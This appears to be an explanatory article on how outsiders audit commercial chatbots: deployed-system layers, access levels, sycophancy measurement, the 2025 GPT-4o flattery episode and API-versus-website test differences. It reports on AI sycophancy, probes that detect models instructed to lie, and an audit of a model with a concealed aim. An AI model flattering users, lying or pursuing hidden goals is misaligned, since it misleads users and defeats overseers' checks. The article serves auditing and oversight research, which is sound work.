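# Independent auditing and disclosure of proprietary chatbot behaviour

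## What a chatbot product is and what outsiders can see of it

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known commercial ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). The companies hold the conversation logs, the hidden instructions and their own test results, while almost everyone else can see only what appears on the screen. Independent auditing means finding out, from outside the company, how such a product behaves.

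An auditor first has to know what the product consists of. The model is the trained network that produces text. People use the deployed system, which is the model together with everything the company has added around it.

### One prompt, from keyboard to answer

Suppose someone opens a chatbot's website and types "Can I still register to vote?"

The company's servers tie the message to an account. The account has a subscription tier and a set of enabled features, and is sometimes part of an A/B test, in which a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. If the memory feature is on, the system may also add notes from earlier conversations. A note that the user moved to Ohio in the spring, for example, could change the answer to a question about voter registration.

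The company places the system prompt, its standing instructions for every conversation, before all this text. *Understanding the Secret Commands Behind AI*, published by the German research centre RC Trust, describes system prompts as plain-language instructions that set a chatbot's tone, values and limits and take priority over what the user types. Here the system prompt might supply today's date or tell the model to refer election questions to an official website.

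Routing software then picks a model. A company may run a fast model alongside a slower one that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and it may send different accounts or requests to different variants without telling anyone. The name in the product's menu therefore does not reliably identify the snapshot, the exact fixed version of the model, that produced a given answer. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare chatbot websites with the corresponding APIs, the paid connections developers use to send prompts to a model from their own software. They could match each website only to the closest version the company had documented.

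A model's training data cannot include a deadline that a state changed after the data was collected, so the system may run a web search and add passages from the results to the model's input. The user typically gets a few links with the answer but no list of the search results that the model did not use.

The model now takes everything gathered so far as one long text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

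pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called temperature. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure, called sampling, until the answer is complete. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the candidates for the first word are "Yes" at 60 per cent, "It" at 30 and "That" at 10. At a temperature of 0.5 the same scores give 78, 20 and 2, so a lower temperature makes the most likely word more likely still. But small chances of a different choice add up over a long answer. If the most likely token had a 99 per cent chance at every step, the system would choose it every time in a 200-token answer only about 13 per cent of the time. Many of the departures are harmless changes of wording, but an early "Yes" in place of "It depends" can change the rest of the answer.

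Separate software may check the user's prompt, the model's draft answer or both, and show a stock refusal instead of the answer. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested chatbots on questions about the 2024 European and US elections. They call such a filter, which sits on top of the model, "active moderation", and further training of the model itself "passive moderation". In July 2024 both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot gave stock refusals to election prompts. Copilot's began "Looks like I can't respond to this topic." Users could learn little from these refusals about which part of the system had blocked the answer.

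Last, the interface (the website or app) turns the output into a page with formatting, links and buttons.

The table below builds on the layer-by-layer breakdown by Wang and colleagues. Its last column lists what the company keeps private unless a contract gives an outside evaluator access or a law gives a regulator access.

| Stage | Ordinary user | API customer | Company (evaluator by contract, regulator by law) |
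|---|---|---|---|
| Account and memory | Own settings; in some products, the saved memories | Only the history the customer sends | Test groups, feature switches, the exact text that memory adds |
| System prompt | Usually nothing, though unofficial copies circulate | The customer's own instructions | The full text in force on a given day |
| Routing | A model name in a menu | The model identifier requested | Routing rules and the exact snapshot |
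| Search | Links with the answer | Output of tools the customer switches on | Queries, full results and selection rules |
| Sampling | One finished answer | Some settings, sometimes word probabilities | All settings, probabilities and server records |
| Filters | A refusal, if one appears | Refusals from any filter that also covers the API | Filter rules and a log of blocked answers |
| Display | The page itself | Raw text | The page's code and its variants |

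A regulator with no legal power to demand records sits in the first column with everyone else.

Two people who send the same question can get different answers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* names three reasons: the model version, its settings and chance. An auditor can account for chance by repeating the question. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline one time in ten, an auditor who asks five times has a 59 per cent probability of never seeing the error, and one who asks thirty times has about a 4 per cent probability. But thirty requests from one account on one afternoon don't show how the chatbot would answer a user with a different memory or subscription, or how it would answer under next week's system prompt.

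### The model, the product and the layers between

An audit of a model examines how the trained network responds to prompts sent fairly directly, usually through the API and under settings the auditor chooses, while an audit of a deployed system examines what people get when they use the app. Results from one do not automatically hold for the other, and Wang and colleagues measured systematic differences between the two routes.

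Neumann and Singh (2025), in *Caught in the Cascade*, argue that this division of labour leaves a gap, which they call the missing middle. Model audits run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Application audits examine only the final output in a particular setting, such as a clinic. Studies of single layers, such as system prompts, mostly leave out how the layers interact. Yet in a working product, each layer's output is the next layer's input, and some layers can override others. For instance, OpenAI's published "chain of command" ranks the platform's instructions above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'.

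Their example is an invented mental-health chatbot. A user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed," and the memory layer adds recent messages about project deadlines and late nights. That pattern triggers the chatbot's workplace-counselling guidelines, and a safety filter combines the signals and escalates the case as possible burnout. An audit of the model would show that it can recognise distress, and an audit of the application would record the help it offered, but neither would explain how the user's remark became a high-priority case.

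In a follow-up paper, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) sort the changes that layers make into five kinds. Layers can add information (search), alter how the model processes it (the system prompt), bring in details about the user (memory), remove or suppress material (filters) and reformat the result (display). Borrowing a comparison from other researchers, they write that the combination is often more like a soup than a salad, because the layers' effects blend and nobody can isolate one to see whether it caused an odd response.

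How much this matters depends on what an auditor wants to know. Neither paper measures how often interacting layers change an answer, and the earlier one cites research suggesting that the core behaviour of larger models is harder to change, which would limit what the middle layers can do. An auditor can find out from the screen whether a chatbot gives people wrong registration deadlines, but not why. A wrong deadline might come from stale training data or a poor search result, and each would need a different fix.

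Responsibility is easier to trace when one company controls nearly all the layers of a product, as when people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on the maker's own website. That company could in principle follow an error back to its source. When a hospital builds a chatbot on another firm's model, each party typically sees only the part it manages, and a doctor using the tool may not know that filters and reference databases have altered the question before it reaches the model.

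### Audit, access, independence and disclosure

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets applicable standards. Within an audit, they distinguish verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the characteristics of a system or organisation. They use "assessment" more loosely for any verification or evaluation, whether rigorous or informal.

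A stricter definition of an audit, used for the most advanced AI companies, requires a third party with deep access to non-public information. Researchers who study online platforms use the word more broadly and also count systematic tests through a public website. Such a test differs from informal testing because it has a stated question or standard and someone accountable for the result.

Access means what the auditor can observe and manipulate, and it comes in degrees. With black-box access, an auditor sends prompts and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the scores behind each word or a sample of internal logs. White-box access covers the full model, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and its training data. These terms mostly describe access to the model, so they can mislead anyone interested in the product. Neumann and Singh point out in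 the 2026 paper that a model can be completely open while the software around it remains a black box.

Evaluators who work under contract are split in the same way. SecureBio, which tests models for biosecurity risks before release, tries to test snapshots as close as possible to the public configuration, including its tools and safeguards. Other contracted tests deliberately use a different configuration. OpenAI (2026) notes that some outside tests of its models' hacking ability run with lowered safeguards to measure what the model can do, and that they do not show how it ordinarily behaves in public products. These testers may know far more about the model than any user does but have little to report about everyday conversations.

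Independence means the auditor's freedom from the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues ask for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between the industry and audit firms, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Greater access tends to reduce independence. A researcher with an ordinary account needs nobody's approval but sees only the outermost layer, whereas deeper access usually requires the company's consent. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessment as something to use "where appropriate" to support a process run by the companies' internal teams.

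Disclosure is information that a company publishes or files about its own system. Even when it is detailed and honest, it is still the company's own account, so auditors treat it as a set of claims to check. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, warn against confusing written instructions with actual performance. If a published system prompt tells a chatbot not to flatter, that is evidence of what the company intended, but auditors still have to measure how much the chatbot's answers flatter.

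### Six obstacles for an outside auditor

1. Randomness. A screenshot of a bad answer proves that the product can produce it and gives no idea how often it does. Wang and colleagues put every test question to every product five times, each time in a fresh chat window.

2. Hidden layers. An outsider can compare what goes in with what comes out, but cannot inspect most of the machinery between, or reliably switch it off. In Gemini, Wang and colleagues found no way to disable web search, so they put a written request not to search in front of each prompt.

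3. Unannounced changes. Companies keep adjusting their products, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Stanusch and colleagues date Copilot's block on election prompts to May 2024, on the evidence of the page's HTML code. Answers that an auditor had collected in April would have described a different product from the one voters consulted before the European Parliament election in June.

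4. Personalisation. Because memory and account settings feed into the answer, a clean test account may get replies that few real users would see. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work by Angelina Wang, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo (2025), in which real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions answered identical prompts differently from a model with no record of the user.

5. Private conversations. Other people can see a public post on a social network, but a chat normally stays between one person and the company. ChatGPT's users send billions of prompts a day, and the audit by Wang and colleagues drew on none of them. It used standard test questions, and its authors caution that the layers may interact differently in longer, more conversational exchanges.

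6. Contracts and secrecy. Terms of service may forbid automated testing of a website, and deeper access usually comes through private contracts whose terms, Brundage and colleagues observe, the public rarely sees. Developers can use those arrangements to influence when a test happens, what it covers and what gets published. Even the open route has its hazards: Wang and colleagues released their website-testing tool with guidance on complying with platform terms, and warned that researchers who repeat the work may face legal barriers.

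## Choosing the question and the access it needs

Audits often begin with a complaint that nobody can test as it stands. For example, "the assistant flatters users more since last month's update" makes or implies four claims: the assistant flatters at some rate, the rate has gone up, the update caused the increase, and the company knew. An auditor with an ordinary account can study the rate and, with some preparation, the increase. Studying the cause and the company's knowledge depends largely on records that only the company holds.

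### Four claims in one complaint

Researchers define sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, but they have measured it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that counted agreement with false statements, support for the user's side in a personal conflict, endorsement of the user's political views, and failure to question how the user framed a request for advice. An update could make a chatbot more likely to take the user's side in a conflict but no more likely to agree with false statements. The auditor therefore has to choose one behaviour and write a rule that two people would apply in the same way, such as "the reply endorses the user's plan and mentions no drawback".

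The rate also depends on the prompts. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found in an experiment that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. They then sent 60 fixed opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. Anyone who can query the models could repeat that test. But it covers only first replies and measures a trend across many models, so it could miss a single product that became worse last month.

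Other researchers have looked at whole conversations. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), three language models rated 838 conversations, averaging ten exchanges each, on eight items scored from 1 to 5. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on participants' own chat histories, where 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. The researchers studied these conversations because of delusional spirals, so the figure should not be applied to everyday uses such as asking for recipes. An auditor who reports a rate has to state which set of conversations it comes from.

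A high rate of flattery isn't by itself evidence of harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 participants, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the flattering chatbot than if they had no chat. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted the reverse. The idea that flattery pushes users towards extreme decisions is a fifth claim, and testing it takes an experiment on people.

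To show that the rate rose, an auditor needs answers to the same prompts from before and after the update. Suppose 30 per cent of replies broke the rule before the update and 40 per cent afterwards. With 60 replies from each period, treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 27, so the auditor can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. With 300 from each, the interval runs from a rise of about 2 points to a rise of about 18.

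The earlier answers are the hardest to get, as one case shows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025, without announcing it in advance, and finished the next day. It changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. An auditor who heard the complaints and started collecting answers on 28 April would have had none from before the update and, a day later, no updated model to test. This is why auditors use drift tests, which put the same prompts to a product at regular intervals.

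In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to changes in training. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To check this explanation, an auditor would need the training records and, ideally, versions of the model trained with and without the new score.

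Whether OpenAI knew its model was sycophantic before launch is a question about people at the company, so prompting the model cannot answer it. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers said before launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that no pre-launch test measured it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that executives were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who had been having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary of their New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that the new version was too sycophantic, and managers released it anyway because users returned to it more often. In both accounts, staff had misgivings and the company decided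 to launch based on user data. The accounts differ on whether anyone had named flattery as the problem, which a dated internal message could settle.

| Claim | Least access likely to settle it | What more access adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant flatters in a given share of replies | An ordinary account, a fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule | Users' own conversations, which show the rate in real use | The share depends on the prompts and the rule |
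| The share rose after the update | The same, plus answers saved before the update | The company's dated record of changes | Another change in the same week could explain the rise |
| A particular part of the update caused the rise | Training records, system prompts, and versions with and without that part | Model internals | Several changes may matter only in combination |
| The company knew before release | Internal test results, messages, launch decisions and staff interviews | A legal power to demand records | Different employees may have known different things |

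### The ladder of access

Access to a model is usually graded from black-box, the most limited, through grey-box to white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what each level can include. Even its black-box level, designed for evaluators who work with a company's cooperation, can include things no customer gets, such as copies of the model saved at various points in training and the option of switching off safety filters. An auditor could run the flattery prompts on the saved copies to see at what stage of training the rate rose.

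With grey-box access, the auditor can read the chance that a reply will open with "Great idea" directly, instead of estimating it by asking the same question hundreds of times. With white-box access, the auditor can also see and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. The auditor can then look for a pattern in the activations that varies with the user's opinion, alter it, and see whether the praise changes.

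Researchers define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune a model (train it further) on the auditor's own data as grey-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count it as white-box in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An audit report is more useful if it lists what the auditor could do than if it gives only a label.

Access to documents and people doesn't fit naturally on this ladder. Casper and colleagues call information about how a company built and deployed a system "outside-the-box" access, and include source code, training data and the findings of internal tests. Charnock and colleagues grade such information by depth. For internal tests, the least a company can offer is a bare assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results.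 A fuller disclosure describes the methods and margins of error, and the fullest includes complete reports and transcripts. Brundage and colleagues add governance records and staff interviews. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, are best placed to obtain these.

Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three levels, pairing black-box access with minimal information, grey-box with substantial and white-box with comprehensive. They wrote the scheme for tests of dangerous capabilities, and it suits everyday behaviour less well. For example, an auditor with comprehensive documents could find out whether a company knew its chatbot flattered users without having any access to the model. Their table of company information also omits users' conversations, which would show how much the chatbot flatters people in practice.

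Time constrains all of these. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, as Charnock and colleagues note, yet the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. Evaluators with so little time usually can't design new tests, so they run existing ones. The company under examination also supplies every document. Brundage and colleagues rank audits partly by how little they rely on the company's own claims. At the top level, an auditor could rule out material deception, but they judge that level not yet feasible.

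### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access falls short of a rigorous audit. Their case has five main premises:

1. A system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions they cannot show that none does.
2. Outputs do not reveal which component produced them. When OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's flattery by changing the system prompt, an outsider could not have told this from a change to the model.
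3. Results depend on the inputs the auditor happens to choose, and a developer who knows the test can correct the answers on it while leaving the flaw in place.
4. Explanations obtained from outside are unreliable. If an auditor asks a chatbot why it praised a plan, the reasons it gives need not match the process that produced the praise.
5. The findings offer little help with repairs, beyond training the model on the examples it failed.

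"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that audits meant to provide a high level of scrutiny need white-box and outside-the-box access, and that auditors should always state what access they had.

One of their examples is sycophancy. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users who say they are conservative or liberal. Querying the model may or may not turn up examples. With white-box access, the auditor could train a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) to tell from the model's internal activations which side the user had declared. If the classifier couldn't tell, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way, since the model would have nothing to act on. This reasoning is sound, but it only helps if the classifier fails. A capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly carry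 some internal trace of it, and a trace doesn't show that the model panders. In practice, the auditor would probably still have to read the model's answers.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that an audit needs at least black-box access to the trained model. They compare access to the trained model with access to three other things: the training data, the training procedure and the model's "skeleton" (its design without the trained weights). The same data, procedure or skeleton can each produce many different models, so an auditor cannot tell from any of these how the released model behaves. Black-box access is the weakest form of access to the trained model. It exposes few trade secrets, costs relatively little, and lets an auditor keep using the same test when the developer changes the model's design.

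Black-box audits can be necessary without being sufficient, and Cen and Alur say outright that they have blind spots. Such audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. To show what training details can reveal, Cen and Alur cite Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Someone who examined the ranking procedure early might have questioned the weighting before its effects appeared. The thumbs-up score in ChatGPT's 2025 update is a close parallel.

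The main disagreement is over how much access auditors should request by default. Cen and Alur think access to the entire training pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work across many systems can't be tailored to each. They also write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for chatbots, because a chatbot's website and API can behave differently. It is also hard to reconcile with one of the open problems they list, that developers can pass audits without meeting the standard in spirit.

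More practically, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Let g be the rise in the flattery rate after the update, minus the rise that counts as tolerable. If the auditor presumes compliance, the starting hypothesis is g ≤ 0, and the auditor has to produce enough evidence to reject it. The company then gains nothing by handing over data. If the starting hypothesis is instead g > 0, the company has to show that flattery stayed within the tolerable limit, which gives it a reason to share its data. In either case, failing to reject the starting hypothesis does not prove it, so an auditor who finds no significant rise in 60 replies cannot report that flattery stayed the same.

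### Measuring what access is worth

Until recently, the argument over access rested mostly on reasoning and scattered examples. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the effects of three resources: how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it could use. The auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task, and its size represented computing power. The researchers trained a probe 64 times for each combination of resources and scored it on cases not used in training.

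They then drew lines through combinations of resources that scored equally well, like contour lines on a map. Where a line slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another, but where it runs parallel to an axis, adding more of the resource on that axis doesn't improve the score.

In the first task the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error most, provided the probe was large enough to use them. With moderately large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. The rate at which a chatbot flatters users is also an average over outputs, so an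 auditor who wants to measure it would probably do better to negotiate for more queries than for access to the chatbot's internals.

The second task was to detect a developer who receives one query and secretly reports the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.50 is chance. Probes given only the outputs stayed at about 0.50, regardless of probe size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised the average AUROC by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the one nearest the input added 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing.

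Both tasks used small classifiers that take in five numbers and return a yes or a no. That gives an outside auditor almost nothing to work with, whereas a chatbot's reply may run to several hundred words, so the results may support Casper and colleagues less strongly than they seem to.

The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A hidden instruction told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe had to decide from the question and reply whether the reply was a lie. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to internals, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Opening further layers added 0.01 or less each. Access to one layer therefore helped more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts, although for one of the four models, Mistral,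 extra data could make up for the missing layers.

The researchers then tried the same probes on kinds of lie they had not trained on, such as a model denying that it knows an answer when the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, two of the models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. More transcripts often made these results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to lie. Similarly, an auditor's flattery detector trained on political agreement might miss praise for a bad business plan, even with full access to the model's internals.

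The probes in these experiments also had a large set of examples labelled with the correct answers, which working auditors rarely have. The access covered internal signals but not the weights or the training data.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had teams investigate a language model with a concealed aim. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the aim, and the team limited to the API did not. The result favours deeper access when an auditor is asking why a model behaves as it does. But the successful team had both resources, so the comparison doesn't show which one it needed. This matters to an auditor looking for the cause of last month's flattery, because a company might agree to a search of its training data but refuse access to the weights.

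## Testing a chatbot through its public interfaces

In a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections of November 2026, seven chatbots answered practical questions about voting. NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that 14 per cent of October's answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

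An auditor can run a test like this without any company's cooperation, but has to decide which public interface to use, what to ask, from which accounts, how often, and how to grade the answers. The dispute over Claude was about the choice of interface.

### API or website

A script can send thousands of prompts through the API overnight, under settings the auditor controls. Website tests are slower and can break when the company redesigns the page, but they cover the interface that ordinary voters use.

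Wang and colleagues tested whether API results hold for chatbot websites by sending identical prompts through both between March and May 2026. They tested seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) on nine benchmarks. Six cover general abilities such as arithmetic and common sense, and the other three cover social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy. The general benchmarks contain 28,659 questions, too many to put through a website repeatedly, so the researchers used 858 highly informative ones. Their software waited until every browser window and API connection was ready, then submitted the prompt to all of them within seconds, so a system was unlikely to be updated partway through a comparison.

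Answers through the API were more accurate than those on the website by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse on the website, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. Website answers were also less consistent: two runs of the same question agreed (both right or both wrong) 94.8 per cent of the time, against 96.9 per cent through the API.

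These averages were enough to reorder the products, even though they look small. The correlation between the systems' rankings by API score and by website score averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On social bias, for example, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5) but lower on the website (90.8 to 93.9).

The average gap was widest on sycophancy. That test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each item pairs a post whose author the forum judged to be in the right with a version rewritten from the other party's point of view. A chatbot fails if it tells both narrators they were in the right. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 27 per cent of the pairs through the API and 56 per cent on the website, so an auditor who used only the API would have reported about half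 the website's rate.

Hidden system prompts are an obvious possible explanation for the gap between API and website results. Wang and colleagues tested this by placing publicly circulating copies, available for five of the systems, in front of the API prompts. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2 to 95.4 per cent, close to the websites' level, but the average absolute accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. For Claude Opus 4.6, the added prompt widened the gap on sycophancy. The API model passed 79 per cent of the pairs without it and 88 per cent with it, while the website passed 68 per cent. Changing the temperature made no significant difference to accuracy. The real system prompts could still be responsible, since the copies may be incomplete or out of date. Part of the gap may also come from using different models, since the researchers could only approximately match the model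 behind each website.

Other comparisons suggest that the gap has no fixed direction. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used the same Reddit material to collect 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Across all the kinds of sycophancy they measured, the rate was higher on the website than through the API by 18 percentage points for ChatGPT and Claude and 10 for Gemini, but 8 points lower for DeepSeek. On the paired quarrels, DeepSeek sided with both narrators 82 per cent of the time through the API and 43 per cent on the website.

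The two teams got different results when they tested ChatGPT 5.3 on the paired quarrels. Klem and Peters found that it sided with both narrators 24 points more often on the website, whereas Wang and colleagues found a difference of 3 points the other way, small enough to be chance. Klem and Peters used ten times as many pairs and required a verdict with no explanation. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise, a subscription for businesses. Any of these differences, or a change to the product between the two tests, could explain the conflicting results.

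Filtering can also differ between a chatbot's website and its API. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (*Dual Standards*, 2026) sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both. GPT-4o, used as the grader, classed 18 per cent of the website replies as moderated for each product, compared with 9 per cent of the API replies for Gemini and 13 per cent for ChatGPT. With only 100 prompts, the five-point difference for ChatGPT could easily be due to chance.

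A chatbot's API and website can also give similar results at first and diverge later. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tracked how strongly chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the website. In a later round, the API score was still 75, but the website's average had dropped to 5.5.

So auditors have no correction factor for turning API results into website results, and to report what voters see, they have to test the website. The API is still useful for trying out prompts, or for running a large set of them cheaply while also testing a sample on the website. Anthropic's objection was therefore fair, and the nonprofit's reply answers it if the web check was large enough. At an error rate of one in three, a check of 50 questions has a margin of error of 13 percentage points either way, so results described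 as "comparable" could still differ substantially.

### Prompts and personas

An auditor who repeats the voting test with 21 questions about registration, identification, postal ballots and polling places, each asked for all 50 states, will have 1,050 prompts. Each prompt needs a correct answer from the state's election office, recorded with the date the auditor looked it up. Before collecting any replies, the auditor should write this answer key and rules for awkward cases, such as whether a reply is wrong if it gives the right deadline for online registration but leaves out the earlier one for registering by post. An auditor who sets these rules after seeing the replies may unintentionally judge one company more harshly than another.

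The wording of a question can also affect the chatbot's answer. Voters tend to type "can i still register" and leave out the state, while benchmark questions are complete and grammatical. An auditor can write several versions of each question or use real users' wording.

To find out what triggers a behaviour, auditors change one element of a prompt and keep the rest the same. Stanusch and colleagues wrote 20 election prompts in matching EU and US versions. In Dutch, Copilot blocked 45 per cent of the US versions and 25 per cent of the EU ones. They also machine-translated their full set of 100 prompts from English into nine other languages and had native speakers check the translations. Copilot blocked 93 per cent of the EU election prompts in English but 23 per cent in Greek, so an audit in English alone would have made the filter look nearly complete.

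In a sock-puppet audit, the auditor sets up accounts that imitate particular users. On a video site, the auditor gives each account a history by playing videos. A chatbot has other sources of information about its user, including the prompt, the language, the location of the internet connection, earlier conversations and saved memories. Stanusch and colleagues imitated Dutch users by routing their automated prompts through several Dutch internet addresses and keeping the browser settings constant. Location is worth fixing even when the audit isn't about it. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, testing from 12 locations in 13 languages, and found that moderation varied substantially by location.

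The simplest persona is a sentence in the prompt, such as "I'm 70 and voting for the first time." It is easy to repeat, but few people introduce themselves this way. Storing the same fact in the account's memory is more realistic. To see whether the chatbot treats older voters differently, the auditor would run two accounts that differ only in that memory and send both the same questions at the same time.

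### Accounts and collection

Most audits instead try to stop the account from affecting the answer. Wang and colleagues opened eleven new accounts, using the same subscription and visible settings for all accounts with the same company. They switched off memory and chat history, sent everything from one network and gave each session a new browser profile with no stored cookies. They also checked whether accounts behaved differently. On the bias benchmark, three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 per cent, a spread that chance could produce, and the scores for the Claude and Gemini accounts were even closer together. All the accounts were on paid plans, so the results may not hold for the free versions.

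Small details of how answers are collected can change what the test measures. One website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the researchers' software typed the text in instead. It saved the complete page for every answer, which lets anyone regrade the answers later. If an answer failed to finish, the software opened a new conversation and tried again, but it never retried a refusal.

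An auditor has to decide how to count refusals. If a chatbot refuses 500 of 1,000 voting questions and gets 50 of the others wrong, its error rate is 5 per cent of all questions or 10 per cent of those it answered. It is clearest to report refusals and errors separately.

Chatbot websites limit how fast researchers can test them, whatever their terms of service permit. Wang and colleagues kept to 150 prompts every three hours and paused for two hours whenever a site displayed a warning. In the study of Gemini and ChatGPT, Lipphardt and colleagues entered the prompts by hand because the sites blocked their automation.

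### How many prompts

The number of prompts depends on the difference the auditor wants to detect. For two chatbots with true error rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of independent prompts each one needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 allows at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. To distinguish a rate of 14 per cent from one of 10 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2104 / 0.0016, or about 1,030 prompts per chatbot. One account sending 150 prompts every three hours would take about 21 hours to send that many. Distinguishing one in three from one in ten, the rates for Claude and ChatGPT in the voting test, would take about 45 prompts per chatbot.

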